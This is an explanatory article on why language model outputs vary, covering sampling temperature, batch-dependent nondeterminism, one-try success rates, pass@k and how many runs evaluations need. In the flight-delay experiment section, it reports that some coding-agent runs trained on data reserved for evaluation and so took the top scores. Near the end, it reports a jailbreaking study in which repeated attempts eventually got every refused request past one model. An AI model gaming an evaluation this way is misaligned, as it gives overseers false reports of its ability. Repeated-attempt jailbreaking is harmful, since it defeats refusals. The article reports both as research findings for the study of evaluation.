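# Random variation in language model outputs: repeated queries, temperature and underestimated capability

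## Why does a language model give different answers to the same question?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it, one small piece at a time. At most steps several continuations are plausible, and the software that runs the model usually picks one at random, giving more likely ones a higher chance. Someone who asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude the same question twice may therefore get the same answer in different words, or two answers that contradict each other. On a hard question, chance can determine whether the answer is right. A single reply may not be typical of the model, which matters to anyone who judges a model by its output, such as a programmer who asks it to look for faults in some code or an official who tests whether it could help someone build a weapon.

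### How the draw works

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for better candidates to come next. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out that this step need not involve chance, because the same text put through the same model with the same arithmetic gives the same scores. Randomness enters at the next step, when separate software called the decoder selects one token.

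The decoder first needs probabilities, and the softmax function makes them out of the scores. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. T is the temperature, a setting that divides all the scores before the conversion. At T = 1 the decoder works with the model's own probabilities. A lower T stretches the gaps between the scores and so favours the likeliest tokens, while a higher T evens out the odds.

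Suppose the next token can only be A, B or C, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 at T = 1. Because exp(z/T) equals exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, changing the temperature to T raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5 the power is 2. The squares are 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.555, so the probability of C falls to 0.0025 / 0.555, or about 0.45%. At T = 0.2 the power is 5, and C comes up about once in 540,000 draws.

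| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.6% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.45% |
| 0.2 | 99.4% | 0.58% | 0.00018% |

Token C's probability falls so steeply at low temperatures because a temperature of T raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power 1/T. At T = 1, A is 14 times as likely as C. At T = 0.5 it is 14², or 196, times as likely, and at T = 0.2 it is 14⁵, or nearly 538,000, times as likely.

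At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the highest-scoring token every time instead, which is called greedy decoding. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the shortest list of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. In the example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with a threshold of 0.9 both keep A and B and remove C, which would otherwise have a one in twenty chance of being drawn.

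The random draws used in sampling come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by a starting number called the seed. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the model can produce the same sampled answer twice.

### One early token can settle the rest

After the decoder picks a token, it appends the token to the text and the model computes new scores for the next position, so each choice affects everything that follows. If C in the example begins the only approach that solves a mathematics problem, and the model completes that approach correctly four times in five, then one attempt at T = 1 succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. At T = 0.2 the probability is at most 1 in 540,000, even if the model always completes the approach correctly. Real answers usually depend less on a single token, because different opening words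 can lead into the same approach and models that write out long reasoning sometimes abandon a bad start.

In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) ran small open models repeatedly on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. One problem asks how many times the function sin(7π sin 5x) reaches zero between 0 and 2π. The key step is to notice that this happens exactly when sin 5x equals k/7 for some whole number k from −7 to 7; the rest is counting. At a temperature of 0.7, two of 1,024 attempts took that step and got the answer. At 0.9 none did; typical attempts listed approximate crossing points and guessed a total.

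Random variation matters more when the model is part of an agent, a system that lets a model act through tools such as search engines, databases or code and feeds the results back to it. Hydari and Iqbal give the invented example of a customer-service agent handling a refund dispute. At T = 1, its next step is to look up the order with probability 0.64, pass the case to a human with probability 0.20, or ask a clarifying question with probability 0.14. Two runs with identical tokens up to this point can therefore take different steps. If only one run looks up the order, the other continues without the order record, so their later steps are based on different information.

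### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

Commercial services often return different text for the same question even with greedy decoding, which removes random sampling and so should give the same text every time. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, warns in its developer documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, tested five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B) with the temperature set to zero and the seed fixed. They ran each model ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Consistency varied widely by task. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 99.6%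 of the questions in a logic task about ordering three objects, but to only half of the questions in college mathematics.

Mixtral on college mathematics was the extreme case. Its median accuracy over the ten runs was 31.5%, but for 75% of the questions at least one run was right, and for only 3% were all ten right. Lucky guesses could account for some of the 75%, since each question had four options and ten independent random guesses would include the right one about 94% of the time. The models are also old, and the prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

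In a further test, Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama model on their own machines, without the usual techniques for serving many users quickly, and the results were deterministic. This helps to locate the cause of the variation.

Computers store numbers at limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Language models add up very long lists of numbers, and a difference in the last digit of a score can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

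Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, argued in September 2025 that the order of addition changes between identical requests because the load on the server varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). Providers process many users' requests together in batches, which grow and shrink with demand. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the routines that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The rounding in one person's answer thus depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The company also argued that a common earlier explanation, that the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.

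Chugh reports in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that the company sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

A more recent experiment found that the disturbance at each step is small. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. The top-scoring token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, always where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts alone a second time produced no changes. In a separate comparison of number formats, a coarser 16-bit format that is common in practice produced 320 changes, and 32-bit numbers produced none.

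A rate of 320 in 32,640 is about 1%. If the changes were independent, an 80-token answer would contain at least one of them slightly more than half the time. This fits the result when the two researchers had a model write out solutions to school mathematics problems in the coarser format, where 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the lone run and the batched one. A test that used only texts of exactly 512 tokens would have missed the effect, because it vanished at that length for every batch size they tried. At 384 tokens it came back for the smaller batches.

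Thinking Machines Lab also published a remedy, a set of arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 61.5% for the company's own version. The team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, got the average slowdown down to 34.35%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The team also added seeds for individual requests, so that sampled answers can repeat as well. *LLM-42* loses less speed by keeping the fast routines. It checks their output against a fixed-order calculation and redoes the tokens that fail, but only for requests that need repeatable answers.

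*DiFR* (2025) notes that these guarantees hold only while the model, the software and the type of chip all stay the same. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many specialised sub-networks, and the choice can depend on other users' requests in the same batch.

Providers also change their systems, on purpose or by accident, and this can alter a model's answers. Cohere, which sells access to its own models, lets customers fix a seed but warns that model updates may invalidate it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure altered Claude's answers. InfoQ (2025) reported that one of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another came from a mismatch between two number formats. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, this fault could remove the most likely token from consideration,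 and an earlier form of it had appeared at temperature zero.

Users can no longer set the temperature on several newer models. Google announced in July 2026 that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and that later models will reject requests that include them. Anthropic has made a similar change. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the three settings as removed in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* and lists the same change for Claude Opus 4.7. Users of these models can still repeat a query, but they cannot adjust how random the answers are.

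### Changes in the question and in the surroundings

Everything so far concerns identical requests. Two other kinds of variation look similar from outside and have different causes.

A model may answer the same question differently when the prompt is worded differently. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three standard benchmarks. It varied the prompts without changing their meaning, by paraphrasing the instruction, relabelling the answer options or adding a space. The benchmark scores changed, and the models' ranges overlapped so much that a tester could often have put a favoured model on top by choosing the wording. Rewording a prompt changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, before one is drawn. Repeating one prompt a hundred times therefore shows how much the answers to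 that prompt vary, but not how the model would have done with a slightly different one.

The other source of variation is the environment in which an agent works. Between two runs, a web page may change, a database may gain a row, or a tool may time out. Hydari and Iqbal observe that fixing the random seed cannot prevent this, and that a repeated run is a different experiment unless the tester freezes or replays what the tools return. If an agent fails at a task it completed the day before, the cause may be random token sampling or a website outage.

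### The one-try success rate

The one-try success rate, written p, is the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds when the model version, prompt, temperature, tools and starting environment are all fixed. (It is unrelated to the p in top-p.) Changing any of these settings may change p, so p describes the model and the set-up together. If decoding were perfectly deterministic and the surroundings never changed, every attempt would repeat the first, so p would be either 0 or 1.

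Testers estimate p by counting successes, and the estimate is imprecise when successes are rare. At a temperature of 0.7, the model solved the mathematics problem in two of 1,024 attempts, which suggests a p of about 0.2%. At 0.9, it never solved the problem. But if p had been the same at both temperatures, a series of 1,024 attempts would still have produced no successes about one time in seven, so this result is only weak evidence that the higher temperature made the model unable to solve the problem.

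A benchmark score also differs from p because it averages over many tasks. A model that scores 50% may have a p of one half on every question, or it may always solve half of the questions and never solve the rest. Repeating the queries would help a lot in the first case but not in the second.

Knowing p helps distinguish what a model *can* do from what it *usually* does. If p is 0.2%, the model usually fails, and a customer who needs one dependable answer can treat the task as beyond it. But someone who can make a few thousand attempts and recognise a correct answer will probably get one.

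A p above zero is not enough, however, to show that a model can do a task. Under plain sampling every token has some probability, so every possible text does too, including a proof of any provable theorem. A useful definition of capability requires success within a realistic number of attempts, and some assurance that the success was more than luck. Wu and colleagues had to check for luck because the answers in the contest they used are whole numbers, which a model can guess. On problems with a success rate below 3%, they had another model, GPT-5, compare the reasoning with solutions written by people. The two successes on the zero-counting problem used the right argument. When they raised the number of attempts from 1,024 to 13,312, correct answers appeared on problems that had none before, but the check indicated that these were guesses.

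## What can a single query show about a model, and what can it miss?

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model has a 10% chance of solving each one on a single try. If the model attempts every task once, it will solve about ten, and in about 95% of runs it will solve between 5 and 16. The score is a fair estimate of how often the model succeeds on its first try, but a poor guide to which tasks it can do, because it had the same chance of solving the 90 or so that it failed. A second run would again solve about ten tasks, and on average only one of them would be a task the model also solved in the first run.

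Collecting more data of the same kind reduces noise, the scatter around the right value, but does not remove bias, which pushes an estimate in one direction. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, prove that a one-run score is an unbiased estimate of the average one-try success rate. Each task adds 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, so on average it adds p, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. The score is biased, however, as an estimate of the share of tasks that the model can solve. With 10,000 tasks like these instead of 100, the score would almost always land within one percentage point of 10%, but it would still miss nine tenths of the tasks the model can solve.

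A score of 10% could also come from a model that always solves the same ten tasks out of 100 and never solves the others. A second run would show the difference, because that model would solve the same ten again.

Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 models on three benchmarks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the work as NIST AI 800-3. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares word problems about small tables of data with questions about whether a logical argument is valid. A group of models averaged about 83% on both sets. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. One wrong answer to a table question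 is therefore better evidence of a lasting weakness than one wrong answer to a logic question.

Coding agents often fail a task on one attempt but solve it on another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems with automated tests to check the solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but could solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts.

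In one task, an agent had to make a small addition to Django, a widely used web framework. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. In the first run, the agent then searched only the file where it assumed the relevant code was, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded. A tester who saw only the first run would have recorded the task as one the agent could not do.

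### How much a failure rules out

If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1, a single attempt fails 90% of the time, and ten attempts all fail about 35% of the time.

A tester usually has the opposite problem, with n failures in hand and p unknown. A common convention is to reject any value of p that would have given this result less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives an upper bound of

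p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row, no successes | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

So one failure rules out almost nothing, since even a model that solves the task nine times out of ten could produce it. Ten failures in a row could still come from a model that succeeds on one attempt in four.

For larger n the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons who have had no complications in a series of more than 30 patients.

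The bound means that if p were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that p lies below the bound, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a website that the agent needs is down all afternoon, the tester learns little more from ten failures that afternoon than from one.

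A tester can use the same formula to plan how many attempts to make. For a 95% chance of at least one success, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). At p = 0.1 that is 29 attempts, and at p = 0.02 it is 149. A tester who stops after ten attempts at a task with p = 0.02 will see no success 82% of the time.

A single success, if it was more than a lucky guess, proves that the probability of success, p, is above zero, whereas no number of failures can prove that p is zero. But one success gives little idea of how often the model would succeed again. By the 5% convention, success on a first try rules out only values of p below 5%.

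### How one run can overstate a model

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks in business software, includes an expense reimbursement task that several models attempted three times. Qwen scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third. Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. With one run each, the ranking of these two models would have depended on which runs the tester saw. Comparing each model's best run would not have solved the problem either, because Opus also peaked at 0.80 and would have looked as good as Qwen.

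Luck of this kind tends to cancel out over many tasks, but choosing the best result afterwards adds a bias. If the model with p = 0.1 on every task goes through the 100-task benchmark ten times, its best run will solve about 15 tasks on average. A developer who publishes only that run reports a success rate of about 15% instead of the true 10%, without inventing anything. The effect is stronger with a single task. Twenty attempts at p = 0.1 will contain at least one success 88% of the time, so someone can usually record an impressive demonstration of a task that the model fails 90% of the time. The demonstration still shows that success is possible, but the 5% lower limit no longer applies, because it assumes that nobody discarded earlier failures.

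The best run may also have scored highest because it broke the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. The main experiment paired three agents with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Each resulting program was scored on a million flights that the agents never saw, by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Ten of the 312 runs broke the rules about data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. The starting program scored 0.715, so rule-breaking accounted for about half of the apparent best improvement.

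After the researchers removed the rule-breaking runs, keeping the best of three attempts typically improved the program by about 0.008 over a single attempt. Keeping the best attempt is a sensible way to get a good program, but it is weak evidence of which agent is better. When the researchers compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one did better 28% to 44% of the time.

### How much scores and rankings move between runs

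On a benchmark with many tasks, much of the random variation averages out, but enough remains to matter when scores are close. Zhang and colleagues had four open models answer every question in four benchmarks 50 times at a temperature of 0.7, and compared the best and worst scores a model could have received from a single run. For the Qwen and Ministral models, the gap ranged from 1.3 percentage points on a benchmark with 12,187 questions to 8.6 points on one with 756. These gaps are roughly what we would expect if the answers to different questions varied independently.

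The largest gap was 18.6 points, for the smaller Llama model on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With that many independent questions, random sampling alone would typically put the best and worst of 50 runs no more than about four points apart, so something that affected whole runs at once probably contributed.

In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) show the effect of benchmark size more directly. They asked six models questions about compass directions, such as which way a person faces while watching the sun set. One benchmark had 100 questions and the other 5,760, and they repeated each up to 30 times. They then worked out how many repeats they needed to predict the average score of a new series of the same length to within a range of one percentage point. At the models' default settings, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo needed no more than four repeats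 on the large benchmark. On the small one, 30 repeats were not enough for two of the models.

Rankings can change even when scores move only a little. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems, in English and Spanish, with and without a request to reason step by step. It ran each test three times at a temperature of 0.7. In 10 of 12 single-run rankings, at least one pair of models appeared in a different order than in the ranking that combined all three runs. Using two runs instead of one removed about 83% of these reversals.

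That last figure probably makes two runs look better than they are, because the researchers checked them against a combined ranking that included those same runs. Two runs supply two thirds of the data in that ranking, so they would tend to agree with it even if all three runs were unrepresentative. Despite the inversions, every statistically significant gap between the leader, Grok-4, and another model remained significant when the researchers used one run instead of three. A single run was enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but it was unreliable for ordering models of similar strength.

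Many published improvements are small enough that random variation between runs could explain them. For example, an agent whose score rises from 31% to 33% in one run may not have improved. On SWE-Bench-Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not reliably reduce the variation. They calculate that, with typical variation, a researcher needs about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2 points, and about 36 runs for 1 point.

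*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar calculation for methods that improve agents automatically. Across nine papers, the median reported margin between such methods was 3.4 points. Detecting a true difference of that size would take 5 to 23 independent runs of each method, depending on the benchmark. Detecting a difference of 1.2 points would take 33 to 181.

### When new tasks help more than repeats

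A tester with a limited number of queries can try more tasks or repeat the same ones. If the tester wants to know whether a model can do one particular task, only more attempts at that task help. For an overall score, the better choice depends on what the score is supposed to measure.

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, a model's average success rate on the exact questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its success rate on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of benchmark accuracy vary only because the model's answers vary, so enough repeated queries can make them as precise as needed. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions are in the benchmark, and repeating those questions cannot remove that uncertainty. As NIST points out, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

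The trade-off has a simple formula. Suppose a tester draws n tasks at random from the wider population and makes k attempts at each. Then the variance of the score, a measure of its scatter around the generalized accuracy, is

(B + W/k) / n

where B is the variance of p between tasks and W is the average of p(1 − p), which measures the noise within a task. More tasks shrink both terms, while more attempts shrink only the second. If the total number of attempts is fixed and new tasks cost nothing, one attempt at each of as many tasks as possible is never worse than repeating fewer tasks.

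How much worse repeats are than new tasks depends on B and W. In the example where every task has p = 0.1, B is zero and W is 0.09, so repeating the 100 tasks ten times is as good as adding 900 new ones. If the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others, B is 0.09 and W is zero, so repeats add nothing. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out a case in between, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. Answering every task a second time cuts the variance by a third, while answering twice as many tasks once each would halve it. Even unlimited repeats could not cut it by more than two thirds.

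In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variance for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model's five runs all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repeats to average out. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the error range by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. There were also too few problems to settle the ranking, with 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models too close to separate.

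New tasks usually cost money, however, because someone has to write each one and check its solution. Zhou and colleagues estimate that on their benchmark, asking the model the same problem more than once becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one answer from the model, and that five attempts per problem are best when a new problem costs about 88 times as much.

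New tasks also help less when they resemble the old ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that all the tasks in SWE-bench come from 12 software projects. If a benchmark has m tasks from each source and results within a source have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with unrelated tasks. With ten tasks per source and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 2.8, so 1,000 tasks give about as much precision as 357 unrelated ones.

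Repeats are more useful for comparing two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard. If both answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores, and most of the remaining variation usually comes from noise in their answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need to be 11 points apart for a standard test to separate them. Comparing them question by question and averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. The main source of variation depends on temperature. On another programming benchmark, it was noise in the answers at a temperature of 0.8 and differences between questions at 0.2. This may partly explain why Zhou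 and colleagues gained so little from repeats at 0.3.

Even a tester who only wants a model's score on a particular benchmark needs some repeats to know how precise that score is, because one attempt per task does not show how much results vary between attempts. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tested a way to limit the repeats, using recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They took one attempt at each of 880 tasks, then a second attempt at 220 of them picked at random, and estimated the noise from the number of tasks on which the two attempts disagreed. Compared with picking 1,100 attempts at random from all the recorded runs, this gave narrower error ranges for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

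## How does the chance of success grow over repeated attempts?

When a tester makes several attempts at every task in a benchmark, the average score is no longer the only useful result. The tester can also count the tasks that the model solves at least once. The standard measure of this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the tasks. All k attempts at a task fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for m tasks with one-try success rates p₁ to pₘ,

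pass@k = (1/m) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

At k = 1, this is the ordinary average score. At higher k, the model gets credit for tasks it solves only now and then, assuming someone can tell which attempt was correct.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded attempts

Testers don't know the true success rates, so they estimate pass@k from counts. Suppose a model succeeds once in ten attempts at a task, and the tester wants to know its chance of at least one success in five. The naive method uses the observed rate of 0.1 as p and gets 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. A better method is to imagine picking five of the ten recorded attempts at random. The pick includes the one success half the time, so the estimate is 0.50.

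With c successes in n attempts, there are C(n, k) ways to pick k attempts, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

which in the example is 1 − 126/252. It is unbiased, because any k of the n attempts are as good as k fresh ones. The naive method comes out too low on average. Underestimating p raises the calculated chance of total failure by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it, so the errors do not cancel.

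*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the estimator to the 2021 paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. It objects to a later misuse in which n is the number of tests run on a single program. A program that passes nine tests out of ten counts as one failed attempt, and the nine passes do not show how a second attempt would go.

The estimator needs at least k attempts per task. With exactly k attempts, the estimate for each task is either 0 or 1, so testers who want a steadier estimate make more than k attempts.

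### Why the average score does not predict the gain

Suppose a model scores 50% on each of two benchmarks with one attempt per task. On the first, every task has p = 0.5, so pass@10 is 99.9%. On the second, half the tasks have p = 1 and half have p = 0, so pass@k is 50% for every k. If p were instead spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, the average would still be 50%, and pass@k would be k/(k + 1).

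| Attempts | Every task at p = 0.5 | Rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Half at p = 1, half at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.0% | 50% |

For a given average score, pass@k is highest when all tasks are equally hard, and real benchmarks score well below this maximum. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models three times on each of 119 positions in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass@1 of 22.1% and a pass@3 of 38.7%. If its success rate had been 22.1% on every position, pass@3 would have been 52.7%. The model also succeeded all three times on 5.9% of the positions, compared with about 1% expected if all positions were equally hard.

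### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

In 2024, developers usually gave a model one attempt at a problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured what happens with up to 10,000. (The title refers to the idea that a monkey typing at random for ever would eventually type any given text.) They used five benchmarks:

- GSM8K, school mathematics problems in words
- MATH, harder mathematics problems
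- MiniF2F-MATH, problems written in the formal language Lean, where a program checks each proof
- CodeContests, competitive programming problems
- SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the SWE-bench software problems

On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. Each attempt was a whole session in which the model read and edited code with software tools, so the experiment stopped at 250 attempts per task. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every task had had a success rate of 15.9%, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them, so the tasks must have varied greatly in difficulty.

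On the other four benchmarks, two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem, and both eventually exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt score. Brown and colleagues also ran other Llama, Gemma and Pythia models on MATH and CodeContests, and the weakest models often improved most. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Some of Pythia's correct answers on MATH may have been lucky guesses, since only the final answer counted. Brown and colleagues found sound reasoning in more than 90% of the 105 correct answers they checked, but those answers came from a Llama model on the easier GSM8K problems. On CodeContests, where guessing a whole program is much harder, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 attempts per problem.

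Repetition could also save money. With the same agent software, five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. One attempt per task with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

All these figures count a task as solved if any attempt was correct. A proof checker or a set of software tests can often find that attempt, but for a mathematics problem in words someone has to choose among conflicting answers. A common method is majority voting, which takes the most frequent answer. On MATH, the smaller Llama model's pass@k rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, a second model that scored the answers, and a combination of the two, but over the same range the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting levelled off at around 100 attempts because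 further attempts only confirm which answer is most common, and a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts is outnumbered by a common mistake.

Newer models have overtaken the 2024 scores. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of 1 September 2026, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have so little room to rise. These scores are only loosely comparable with the 2024 ones because, according to the SWE-bench website, people screened the tasks in Verified, while Lite is a set of 300 chosen to make testing cheaper. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Even so, the cost is now much lower. At 2024 prices, 250 attempts with the DeepSeek model cost about $1.80 per task, while Vals AI lists a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, at 88.8% for about one cent per task.

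### Why the last tasks take so many attempts

On a single task, each further attempt multiplies the chance of total failure by the same factor, 1 − p. This is exponential decline, and it is fast. At p = 0.1, every 22 attempts cut the remaining chance of failure to about a tenth. Whole benchmarks behave differently. Brown and colleagues found that pass@k often roughly followed

−log(pass@k) ≈ a k⁻ᵇ

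where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. Once pass@k is high, the left side is almost equal to the share of failures that remain. Under this power law, it takes a *doubling* of the attempts to reduce the failures by a fixed factor, so each further gain costs more than the last.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how failure rates that fall exponentially on each task can average to a power law across a benchmark. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the tasks whose chance of success per attempt, p, is well above 1/k, and has almost certainly not solved those whose p is well below it, so the unsolved share is close to the share of tasks with p below about 1/k. If the share of tasks with p below x shrinks in proportion to xᵇ as x approaches zero, the unsolved share shrinks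 in proportion to k⁻ᵇ. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law for the benchmark implies this pattern among its hardest tasks.

The evenly spread rates in the table correspond to b = 1. The share of tasks with p below x is x, and the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so doubling the attempts roughly halves it. On real benchmarks, the unsolved share can fall much more slowly. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, assumed that each task's failure probability comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. This also produces a power law, and when Levi fitted it to the results of Brown and colleagues, the exponent b was typically about 0.35. At that value, halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many attempts.

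The explanation also accounts for an exception. In an experiment on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with a request it should refuse, the failures for one Llama 3 model fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request eventually succeeded against this model within the permitted number of attempts. There was therefore no long tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

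Levi also tried a different explanation, in which attempts at the same task resemble one another and later ones add less and less. It fitted the curves about as well, so the shape of a benchmark's curve doesn't show which explanation is right. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each task separately and found that the failure rate fell exponentially, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The standard estimator uses only the number of successes, not their order, so it produces a nearly exponential curve for any task when k is well below n. A better reason to prefer Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is that Brown and colleagues, who collected the data, drew every attempt separately from the same prompt and settings.

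### Predicting many attempts from a few

Running thousands of attempts per task takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict pass@k from far fewer. The most common method plots pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this often fails badly and can predict success rates above 100%. One reason is that the early part of a curve may mainly reflect the many tasks a model solves quickly, while later gains depend on the few it solves very slowly.

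Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how p varies across tasks. They assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, choose the one that best fits the observed counts, and calculate pass@k from it. They give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. This avoids wasting attempts on measuring the difference between a task with p = 0.25 and one with p = 0.75, since both are almost sure to be solved at large k.

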